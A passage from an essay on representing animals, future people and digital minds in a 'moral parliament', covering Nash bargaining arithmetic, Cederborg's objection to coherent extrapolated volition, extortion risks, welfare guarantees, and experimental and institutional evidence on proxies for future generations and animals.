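If neither side gets anything without a deal, a split of 80 and 20 scores 60.6, compared with 58.0 for 90 and 10 and 59.1 for 70 and 30. When units transfer one for one, the highest-scoring split gives each side its disagreement point and divides the rest in proportion to their weights.

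| Without a deal | People, no deal | Animals, no deal | People, deal | Animals, deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side gets anything | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| People keep 60 | 60 | 0 | 92 | 8 |
| People keep 60 and animals suffer | 60 | −20 | 108 | −8 |

In the last row, people get all 100 units and another eight at the animals' expense. The proxies accept because −8 is better than −20. The proxies' seats help the animals, but the animals' lives are still worse than nothing. To bring the animals up to 0, the proxies would need a third of the weight instead of a fifth. Each further unit of suffering at the disagreement point adds 0.8 to what people get from the deal, so people gain by treating animals worse before the bargaining starts.

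These figures depend heavily on the transfers being one-for-one. If people lose only a tenth of a unit for each unit the animals gain, the disagreement points in the last row lead to 93.6 for people and 64 for animals. Some improvements, such as perches for hens, may well take that little from people.

Nash derived his solution from four conditions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues list. One requires the deal to stay the same if a side measures its welfare on a different scale. As with the "equal say" methods, a being therefore gains nothing by reporting larger numbers, but its capacity for agony counts only if a designer has included it in the weights.

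A small side does well when there is an option that both sides like nearly as much as their own favourite. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one option is worth 1 to the first side and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a third is worth 0.7 to each. Suppose people are the first side and animals the second, with the same weights as before, and the disagreement point gives each side its worst result. The solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of the people's favourite and a two-thirds chance of the compromise. It is worth 0.8 to people and about 0.47 to the animals, who would get only 0.2 without the compromise. A proxy might therefore achieve more for the animals by finding a good compromise, such as a better barn design, than by winning extra seats.

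Real bargainers may not reach Nash's solution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, theorists have proposed several rival solutions, and precedent often influences negotiations more than the theory suggests. The result also depends on the bargaining rules. If the people's delegates could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in the last row, they could offer the animals −19.99 and keep 119.99. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't claim that bargaining is the best way to handle moral uncertainty. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively prefer a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, and in the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave the question open.

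### Where the bargaining starts

When theories bargain inside one person's head, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore think we should pick whichever disagreement point makes the whole method work well. If bargaining over hens failed, however, farmers would go on keeping them as they do now.

Present practice is the realistic disagreement point for an assembly of real people, because members can refuse any deal that is worse for them than walking away. But using this disagreement point lets members benefit from harm they are already doing, as in the last row of the table.

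A disagreement point of no interaction would remove that advantage. It corresponds roughly to the middle row, though people might keep less than 60 if they gave up eggs. This is easiest to apply to wild fish, which people could leave in the sea. Without human involvement, farmed hens would not exist and no digital mind would ever run, so for them the 0 stands for having no life at all. People alive today cannot avoid affecting Rosa, the woman born in 2200, so the nearest equivalent for her is that they leave the groundwater as they found it.

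The ownership rule that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose works well for a charity budget, but it doesn't protect a represented being from what others do with their shares. A proxy for hens that owned 20% of a farm budget could improve some barns while the other 80% still paid for cages.

Bargaining in the moral parliament usually starts from a lottery over who decides. If the winner takes all 100 units and leaves the other side with 0, people can expect 80 and animals 20, and no deal improves on this for both. The animals' 20 is far better than the −8 they get when bargaining starts from present practice.

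### One per cent of the population

Starting from a lottery gives enormous leverage to anyone who strongly wants to hurt other people, as Thomas Cederborg (2023) showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which discusses Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, and gave a simpler version of it. Suppose 1% of people are "trolls" who would most like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, everyone else can expect the lottery to be worth

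0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99% would do better to let the trolls use every resource as they like, provided the trolls promised not to create hell. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to start from the lottery.

How much the trolls would take depends on what else they want. If they would be almost as happy with a few galaxies of their own, a small share might be enough. Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who are harder to satisfy because they think everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. They would give up a small chance of that punishment in return for a large chance of a lesser one. If the worst punishment is −10,000 and the fanatics are 1% of the population, the heretics can expect about −99 from the lottery, so they would agree to a certain punishment of −50. The lesser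 punishment could be almost arbitrarily bad, because a clever enough AI can always think of something far worse. A commenter on the post adds that the problem could also arise in less extreme cases, such as among five people with a cake if one of them is a sadist.

Removing the lottery would end the fanatics' leverage, but Cederborg points out that a narrow majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

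### Beings who are cheap to hurt

In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates and torments 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible. The heretics' delegates agree to this to avoid something worse. The created minds have no delegates because they don't exist until after the vote.

Digital minds are vulnerable to being used as hostages because copying a miserable mind takes few resources and every copy adds to the suffering. Farmed animals are vulnerable because people already control billions of them. Harming these beings gives someone leverage only if somebody else cares about the harm, and a proxy's job is to care. Appointing proxies could therefore make the beings more useful as hostages.

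Suppose the animals' proxies in the table also speak for digital minds, and people can add 100 units of suffering to the last row's disagreement point by running miserable digital minds. The deal then gives people 188 and leaves the represented beings with −88.

In the Forethought essay on compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example. Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources for purposes he thinks worthless. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. If bad things take fewer resources to produce than good ones, or matter more, carrying out even a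 few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. They say they haven't studied the subject closely, and that there is little public writing on it, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely.

A parliament could refuse to count anything that a side would do only to improve its bargaining position. It would still count ordinary farming, because farmers keep hens for eggs whether or not anyone bargains. It would exclude the extra 100 units, so the deal would go back to 108 and −8. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or that it would last.

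This rule wouldn't stop Cederborg's fanatics, because they are not bluffing. He proposes instead that the AI should ignore a preference about any person whose wishes it follows, unless the preference shows concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI considering it. Nobody could then use the threat of the worst punishment against the heretics.

The rule does much less for hens, even if a designer extends it to them, because it blocks malice and hens suffer mostly from indifference. Most people who buy cheap eggs have a preference about eggs, not a wish to hurt hens. The rule would also have to cover minds that don't yet exist, or the fanatics could create new victims it doesn't protect.

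### What a proxy can offer

The animals' proxies have power in the formula only because somebody gave them a weight of 0.2. In a real negotiation, they would need something the other side wants. Hens can't strike, Rosa can't repay people who died before she was born, and digital minds might be able to refuse to work, but only if their makers haven't trained them not to. Proxies can usually trade their votes on other matters, but if votes are proportional to stakes, they may have no votes on those matters.

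According to the lecture notes *Contractualism on animals*, if morality is a contract that rational agents make out of self-interest, it looks obvious that only rational agents will have moral standing. A simpler argument is that contractarians must exclude anyone who cannot actually consent. Eggers rejects it because modern versions of the theory rely on a purely hypothetical agreement. This reply allows a proxy to agree on a hen's behalf, but it doesn't give the other parties a reason to offer the hen anything.

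Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a delegate in this position. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car, but a malaria charity could use the money to save a child's life. He mostly believes in a common-sense morality that leaves the choice to him, but gives some credence to Peter Singer's view that he must donate. The Singer delegate pleads for the money. The common-sense delegate doesn't mind either way, and there is nothing to offer him. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may give all the money, or only the Singer delegate's share of it.

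This rule would be harsh on a hen, because her proxy might fail to get her the better bedding even if people did not care at all which kind she had. The rule is also hard to reconcile with another of Nash's conditions, that bargainers should never pass up an option that is better for one side and no worse for the other. A parliament that applied this condition strictly would give the hen the better bedding without asking for anything in return, which seems right.

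A proxy's chances also depend on which questions are bargained over together. In a case that Kaczmarek and colleagues take from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two moral theories. One gives much more weight to the choice about money than to the choice about killing, and the other does the reverse. If the theories bargain over both choices at once, each prevails on the choice to which it gives more weight, so Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. If they bargain over one choice at a time, they have nothing to trade, and each choice is decided by a coin toss.

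Kaczmarek and colleagues would combine all the choices a person can decide on at the same time. In an assembly, whoever sets the agenda controls which choices are decided together. A chair who always put cages and the tax surplus in separate sessions could make it much harder for the hens' supporters to trade, without taking away any of their seats.

### Harm to some hens for the benefit of others

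Suppose each of 900 hens will have a welfare of −4 if there is no deal. The people's delegates offer to move 800 of them to good barns, where each would have a welfare of 2, in exchange for moving the other 100 to harsher cages, where each would have −5. The hens' total welfare would rise from −3,600 to 1,100. A trustee for all the hens would probably accept, but a trustee for one of the 100 would refuse.

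If nobody knew which hens would go to the cages, each hen could expect about 1.2, so every hen's trustee could accept. That argument fails if everyone knows beforehand which hens will lose, for example because all 100 belong to one breed.

Moral theories differ on such exchanges. Shulman and Bostrom mention versions of the asymmetric view on which people must keep the total welfare of future beings above zero, so enough happy lives can make up for miserable ones. On other versions, happy lives cannot do this. A trustee who added up the hens' welfare would be taking a side in this dispute.

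Often the trustee can ask for a better offer. The 100 hens could stay at −4 while the other 800 got 1.875 each, which gives the same total of 1,100 and leaves no hen worse off than she would be without a deal. A parliament could encourage such offers by forbidding trustees to accept less for any individual than she would get without a deal. But this rule would occasionally block a deal that helped nearly every hen, because the people might be offering the barns only to get the harsher cages.

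### Vetoes, minimums and forbidden motions

Guarantees protect beings whatever the bargainers decide. A veto is the simplest kind, but it only preserves whatever happens when a motion fails. Rosa's proxy could veto the pumping before it began, and a proxy for digital minds could block a plan to create miserable ones. The hens' proxy could stop farmers from making cages smaller but could not remove cages already in use. If the rules made permission to use cages expire every year, the proxy could end their use by vetoing the renewal.

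A veto also improves a proxy's bargaining position. If the animals' proxies could veto every harmful use of animals, the bargaining would start from the middle row of the table instead of the last, and the animals would get 8 instead of −8. But a proxy for ten million insects could use the same power to stop every new road, so vetoes would have to be limited to severe harms.

A minimum level of welfare gives less power to any one proxy. Suppose no deal may leave animals below 0. Starting from the last row, the bargainers would settle on 100 for people and 0 for animals. If the minimum also applied when bargaining failed, people could not use the animals' suffering as a disagreement point, and the result would be 92 for people and 8 for animals. The second version is better for the animals but harder to enforce, because it binds people who have refused to make a deal.

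Some minimums would require very few resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in the Forethought essay, recommend setting aside a small fraction of all resources for moral views that are easy to satisfy. Humans might need a minimum too, much like the 0.01% of resources that Shulman and Bostrom would reserve for them in a world of super-beneficiaries.

A parliament could also forbid some motions, such as those to create minds whose lives would be worse than nothing. Shulman and Bostrom argue that humanity can thrive without such lives, and that preventing them is extremely important on many moral views. They think measures against the highly efficient production of misery should be part of any consensus, even if they disadvantage humans somewhat.

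A ban would also greatly reduce the trolls' leverage. If a troll who won the lottery could not create hell, and could at worst leave everyone else with nothing, the others could expect 0.99 from the lottery instead of −0.01. They would then give up at most 0.01, rather than everything, to satisfy the trolls.

### Whose morality the guarantee expresses

The main objection to guarantees is that they impose one moral view on everyone. Guaranteeing hens a minimum means deciding that they matter before the delegates meet, even though views that ignore hens may hold 83 of the 100 seats. Yudkowsky refused to write such protections into his proposal for a similar reason. Someone convinced that insects suffer might also want to guarantee every insect a minimum, which would place an enormous burden on people who think insects feel nothing.

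Defenders of guarantees can reply that bargaining can't begin until someone chooses a disagreement point, and that this choice also expresses a moral view. Starting from present practice treats people as entitled to what they now take from animals, while starting from no interaction treats them as not entitled to it. The reply answers the complaint that guarantees spoil an otherwise neutral procedure, but it doesn't show which guarantees are right.

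The objection is weakest against a narrow guarantee, such as a ban on creating minds in agony. Most people would give up almost nothing under this ban, and it would protect them from trolls who threatened minds they cared about. Even delegates who never think about farmed animals would have a reason to vote for it, so nobody would need to impose it on them. The objection is stronger against a high minimum for every farmed animal, because many members would lose something they value and would have to accept a moral view they reject.

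Guarantees can also harm the minorities they are meant to protect. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in the Forethought essay that a majority might ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. If members can permanently block motions, they could use that power against the proxies, for instance by forbidding any vote on farming. Keeping the list of guarantees short and requiring a large majority to extend it would reduce that risk.

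Even a good guarantee covers only the harms its drafters foresaw. A ban on cages, for example, would not stop farmers from breeding hens that lay so many eggs that their bones weaken. A proxy with a seat could object to such breeding at the next session.

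## How appointed representatives have performed

A proxy who objects to a motion that would harm hens helps them only if other members change their votes. Since 2014, economists in Japan have been running experiments to test whether proxies change other members' votes, with students standing in for successive generations. The people represented gain or lose yen, so the effects on them are easy to measure. Governments have also appointed commissioners for future people and advocates for animals, but the effects of these appointments are much harder to measure.

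### One negotiator in a group of three

The experiments belong to Future Design, a research programme on how to get people to put later generations ahead of their own immediate gain. *Future design* (Saijo 2025) reviews the programme's first decade. Saijo helped found the programme and so has a stake in its success, but also reports failures.

In the first experiment, at Kochi University of Technology, each generation was a group of three students. They had ten minutes to choose between option A, worth 3,600 yen, and option B, worth 2,700 yen, and to agree on how to share the money. Choosing A reduced the value of both options by 900 yen for every later generation.

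| Group | Money if every group chooses A | Money if every group chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 | 2,700 |
| Second | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Third | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Fourth | 900 | 2,700 |
| Fifth | 0 | 2,700 |
| Total | 9,000 | 13,500 |

A group always earns 900 yen more by choosing A, whatever earlier groups did, and later groups cannot reward or punish it. In seven of the twelve chains of groups, one member of each group drew a card telling them to negotiate on behalf of later groups. That member was still paid from the current group's money.

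Of the 25 groups without a negotiator, 7 (28%) chose B, compared with 21 of the 35 groups with one (60%). A group with a negotiator therefore cost the next group 360 yen on average, compared with 648 yen for a group without one. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all 60 groups were independent. But each group could see earlier groups' choices on a whiteboard, and there were only twelve separate chains of groups, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

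The negotiators seem to have persuaded people. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the other members of their groups favoured B, compared with 28% of members in groups without a negotiator. Discussions with a negotiator also lasted longer, at nearly six minutes compared with three and a half. But about three in ten negotiators ended up favouring A themselves, against the interests of the people they were supposed to represent.

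The researchers also used a questionnaire to identify students who generally care about what strangers get. When all three members of a group were such students, about half the groups chose B, with or without a negotiator. The negotiator made a clear difference only in the other groups. That is encouraging for hens, since most people in the population of 100 give little weight to animals.

Less encouragingly, the students may have been trying to please the professors who ran the experiment, as the researchers themselves note. They add that participants could see members of later groups in the waiting room. Someone representing Rosa, who will be born in 2200, cannot see her.

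### From Kochi to Dhaka

The negotiator had no effect when researchers repeated the experiment in Dhaka, Bangladesh. According to Saijo, about 30% of groups chose B with or without one. The researchers then gave the role to all three members of each group. Members first imagined that they were the next generation and said what they would want the current one to choose. They then returned to their own position and chose again, with a majority vote if the two answers differed. More than 80% of groups now chose B.

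A field experiment in Nepal varied how decisions were recorded rather than who made them. The share of participants who chose the sustainable option was 64% when the reasons for a choice weren't published, and 85% when the researchers published the reasons and kept them for later generations.

Both changes would be easy to make in a moral parliament. Before a vote on cages, the rules could require every delegate to state what the hens would want, and the clerk could publish each delegate's reasons for voting. This might achieve more than adding one proxy whom the other delegates can ignore. Part of the effect in Dhaka may come from embarrassment, though, because it is awkward to choose A just after saying that your successors would want B. The embarrassment might wear off in an assembly that did the exercise every week.

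The Dhaka method also relies on people being able to guess what the absent party wants. This was easy when the next group wanted more money, but it is harder with a hen. As Barry argued, imagining oneself as an animal adds nothing to one's knowledge of what it suffers.

Speaking for the future can also change how people treat each other. In another experiment that Saijo describes, people of higher social status kept more for themselves when dividing income within the present generation. When participants considered the same division as imaginary future people, they shared the income almost equally. This fits Thompson's view that a role can change the attitudes of the person who fills it. A proxy appointed for one purpose may therefore start to pursue others, such as equal incomes today, which people in 2060 may or may not want.

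### A town that raised its water rates

Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, was the first to use Future Design in its planning. In 2015 it asked residents to help write a vision for 2060. Over six months, some groups planned from a present-day point of view. Others imagined that they had travelled to 2060 without ageing, and wore traditional festival coats to help them take on the role.

Saijo reports that the first kind of group mostly described present worries, such as a shortage of nursing homes, as future problems. The imaginary future residents were more inventive and proposed turning a local mountain into a nature park dedicated to the author Kenji Miyazawa, whom it had inspired. In a later session on the water supply, the same citizens proposed raising water rates, which the town then did.

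The mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" in 2018 and set up an office for the work, which later became a department. According to Osaka University, the town used the method in 2019 to draw up its comprehensive plan, its main administrative document.

The higher water rates are the best evidence in this work that imaginary future people can affect a real, costly decision. But no similar town held ordinary meetings about the same pipes at the same time, so it is hard to know whether Yahaba would have raised its rates anyway. The residents had also taken part before, and people who come back for a second round are probably more public-spirited than their neighbours. How much the people of 2060 benefit will depend on how well the town spends the money.

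### Giving somebody a second vote

A proxy vote is easier to introduce than months of meetings. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents vote on behalf of their children. The proposal had a loose precedent in the French protectorates of Tunisia and Morocco, which gave fathers of four or more children a second vote between the two world wars. Several laboratory experiments have extended proxy voting to people who do not yet exist.

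In the usual version, two participants represent the present and a third represents the future. The first two vote on how to divide money among all three. Under proxy voting, one of them gets a second vote to cast on behalf of the third, but may use it however they like.

Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo (2015) found in *Hearing the voice of future generations* that half of the participants who had voted for the future when everyone had one vote switched to the present when the other voter received a second vote to cast for the future. Adding a vote for the future therefore reduced the support it already had.

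There are at least two possible reasons for this. People may think that the future no longer needs their help, or they may resent having less power than the other voter. Kamijo, Hizen and colleagues (2019), in *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation*, tried to separate the effect of unequal power from that of the second vote's purpose. The 321 students could give everyone 500 yen, or give the two present members 600 yen each and the future member 300. The instructions explained to 162 of them that the second vote was for the future generation, and gave the other 159 no reason for it.

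The researchers had considered a theory that giving one person a second vote should make the other voter more generous. If the person with two votes casts both the same way, the other voter cannot change the result and so can vote for the equal division without losing anything. But when the instructions gave no reason for the second vote, support for the equal division among people with one vote fell from 35% to 30%. If the second vote made no difference, a change that large would arise by chance only about 6% of the time. When the instructions explained the second vote, support went from 37% to 38%. After allowing for other differences between the students, those who heard the explanation were 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the equal division.

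The large switch in the 2015 experiment did not recur, and an explanation seems to help, perhaps because delegates accept seats for hens more readily if they accept the reason for them. The risk of switching still matters for the mixed parliament, which gave 34 seats to animals and 8.5 to the view that counts both animals and people. That calculation assumed that people would keep their views once the animals had delegates. If half of the sympathisers switched sides, as in the 2015 experiment, the animals' side would fall from about 43 seats to about 38, still far more than the 17 it gets from opinions alone.

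In the 2019 experiment, about 70% of proxy votes went to the equal division, compared with 31% of the votes the same people cast for themselves. Most of them evidently understood the job and did it. But a proxy vote is only one of three votes, and present voters can still win with the other two. If everyone who supported the equal division with their own vote also supported it with their proxy vote, it would win about 46% of the time, up from 37% under ordinary voting.

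### Smaller effects outside the original design

Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, tried proxy votes in the game with options A and B. The 144 students voted separately, without discussion, for every possible history of earlier choices. A computer then combined their votes into millions of random chains of six groups.

In *Proxy Voting for Future Generations*, Miyake, Hizen and Saijo (2023) recruited 54 visitors to a university festival, including parents, rather than only students. They assigned the second vote first to parents with children under the voting age. Voters chose between a division that favoured the present, one that favoured the future and an equal one.

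| | What the percentage measures | One vote each | One member has a proxy vote | Every member has a proxy vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katsuki and Hizen | Groups choosing the sustainable option | 9% | 15% | 17% |
| Miyake and colleagues | Votes for the equal or future-friendly division | 47% | 52% | Not tested |

The first row shows a real but small improvement. The result in the second could easily be due to chance, and with 18 groups the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

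Only about half of the proxy votes in Katsuki and Hizen's experiment went to the sustainable option. At the festival, 5 of the 18 proxy votes went to the division that was worst for the person they were meant to help. All five came from people who also voted for that division on their own behalf. It gave 1,400 yen to each present member and 600 to the future one, while the future-friendly division reversed those amounts. It also produced the largest total, 3,400 yen compared with 2,600 under the future-friendly division. That would be a good reason for a delegate who represents utilitarianism to choose it, but a proxy for the future member should have asked for the 1,400.

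Parents were not especially good proxies. After adjusting for age, Miyake and colleagues found that parents were less likely than other people to vote for either of the divisions that were better for the future, while older people were more likely to. Only 13 of the voters were parents, so this is weak evidence. They also describe a larger online experiment with a similar result. In it, 2,000 parents voted on how much everyone should donate to organisations working for a better future society, and the median proposal decided the amount. When parents of younger children could make a second proposal on their children's behalf, the donation was smaller than when every parent made one proposal.

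The result about age fits Saijo's impression that older people, who tend to cling to the status quo in ordinary meetings, become more inventive than younger people when they act as future people. Saijo says this impression is subjective and needs proper testing. But together these findings give designers some reason to doubt that proxies for future people should be young or have children just because such people seem closer to the future.

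Giving excluded people their own votes may work better than giving members of the majority extra votes to cast for them. *Votes for excluded minorities and the voting behavior of the existing majority* (Hizen, Kamijo and Tamura, 2023) compared the two reforms. Direct votes raised the share of votes in the minority's favour, but by less than expected, because some of the majority changed their own votes to protect their payoffs. Proxy votes did not raise the share. Emma, the digital mind whose maker keeps her from having political views, might benefit from direct votes if she were free to form such views, but hens and unborn people would still need proxies.

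### Why talking worked better than voting

The negotiator in the first experiment raised the share of groups choosing B by 32 percentage points, while a proxy vote in the same game raised it by about five. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different students, and groups that talked chose B more often even without a negotiator. Still, a negotiator can change two other people's minds, while a proxy vote cast in private might change only the voter's. The person casting the proxy vote also had their own vote, so the proxy vote drew their attention to the future for only part of each decision.

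A moral parliament includes both discussion and voting, so the result with the negotiator is probably more relevant. It suggests that a proxy's right to speak may matter more than a few extra seats. But the negotiator had one listener on each side and ten minutes of their attention. A proxy for hens addressing 99 other delegates would have a much smaller share of the conversation, and none of these experiments tested a group larger than three.

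These experiments also left out the features that were supposed to protect minorities in a moral parliament. Participants voted on one question at a time, so a proxy had nothing to trade, and the majority won outright. Giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote can matter as much as adding proxy votes. Under ordinary voting, a third of the first generation in Katsuki and Hizen's experiment voted for the sustainable option. If three such people vote independently, a majority chooses that option only 26% of the time. With proportional chances, it would win 33% of the time, even without proxies. If everyone also had a proxy vote, and half of those votes went to the sustainable option, its chance would rise to 42%.

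In all the versions with a negotiator or a proxy vote, the representative's pay depended on what the present group received. Researchers could easily instead pay representatives what the people they represent receive. This would show how much of the disappointing result comes from a conflict of interest and how much from indifference or confusion. The answer would matter for a parliament, since a trustee for hens who buys cheap eggs has a small conflict of the same kind.

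The experiments also reveal little about whether proxies can judge what somebody else needs, because everyone knew that later groups would prefer more money. In a harder test, the represented people would choose in secret between goods that they value differently, and researchers would compare the proxy's guesses with those choices. They could test a language model in the same way, by asking it to speak for a group of people and then asking the people themselves. For hens, they could compare the model's predictions with the results of preference tests that it had never seen. A speech on behalf of hens may be fluent and change votes, but neither is evidence that the speaker is right about them.

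### Commissioners for future people

Unlike laboratory proxies, real offices for future people have had to survive disputes with governments. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills. He was also entitled to reasonable time to prepare his comments, which in practice let him delay a bill. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and it later abolished the post.

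In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as ombudsman for future generations. He could investigate complaints from citizens and intervene in court cases. The office lost its independence in 2012 under a new constitution, and its role passed to a deputy of the general ombudsman.

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 created a commissioner with weaker powers. Saijo cites the act as a promising innovation because it gives the unborn a representative in present decisions. The commissioner can review how public bodies take the long term into account and make recommendations that those bodies must answer, but cannot veto anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, served a full term, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023.

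The Israeli commissioner's power to delay bills gave members of the Knesset a reason to dislike him, and they decided whether to replace him. A hens' proxy would face the same danger if people who like cheap eggs could dismiss her. But three cases are too few to show that a representative of the future cannot be both strong and permanent. Hungary merged its other specialist ombudsmen into the same office at the same time, so its government was not singling out future people. Wales also differs from the other two in its politics, and its commissioner might have survived with stronger powers.

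The effects of these offices are even harder to establish than the reasons for their survival. Howe opposed a plan for a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh government cancelled it, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. The First Minister gave the cost and the environmental damage as reasons. Howe's objections may have changed the decision, or they may have given the government a respectable argument for saving money. Researchers in the laboratory could compare groups with and without a negotiator, but nobody can observe what the Welsh government would have decided without Howe. Even if she did change the decision, people who would have used the road in 2050 might have wanted it.

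The United Nations has gone less far. In September 2024, its member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In it, they took note of a proposal for a special envoy for future generations and planned a high-level meeting in 2028 to review progress. An envoy could speak for future people but would have no vote on what the member states do. The negotiator in Kochi had a similar role but also took part in the decision.

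### Advocates for animals

The United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 set up an Animal Sentience Committee. The committee can report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might harm animals as sentient beings. The law covers vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. The responsible minister must respond in Parliament within three months of a report but need not change the policy.

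In terms of the moral parliament, the committee has a right to speak and a right to an answer, but no seats. The experiment in Nepal gives some reason to think that having to publish reasons can influence a decision. But a minister can satisfy the law by considering the animals' interests and then deciding against them. Finding out whether the committee helps animals would require comparing policies before and after its reports, then checking what happened to animals on farms and in the sea. Counting the committee's reports or the ministers' replies would measure only their activity.

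From the early 1990s, the Swiss canton of Zurich paid an animal advocate, a lawyer who could represent animals in criminal cruelty cases, see the case files and appeal. The last holder of the post, Antoine Goetschel, became famous in 2010 for a case on behalf of a pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land. The court acquitted the angler. In March of that year, about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to give every canton such an advocate, and Zurich abolished its own post soon afterwards.

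An advocate like this can enforce only the protections that lawmakers have already granted. Goetschel could argue that someone had broken the law on cruelty, but he could not vote to change what the law allowed farmers to do, so he could do very little in court for hens in legal cages. The pike case also could not help the pike, which had died before the case began. An advocate with access to prosecutors' files may still have made ordinary cruelty cases more thorough. This would be easier to check than most claims about representation, by comparing convictions and penalties in Zurich with those in similar cantons.
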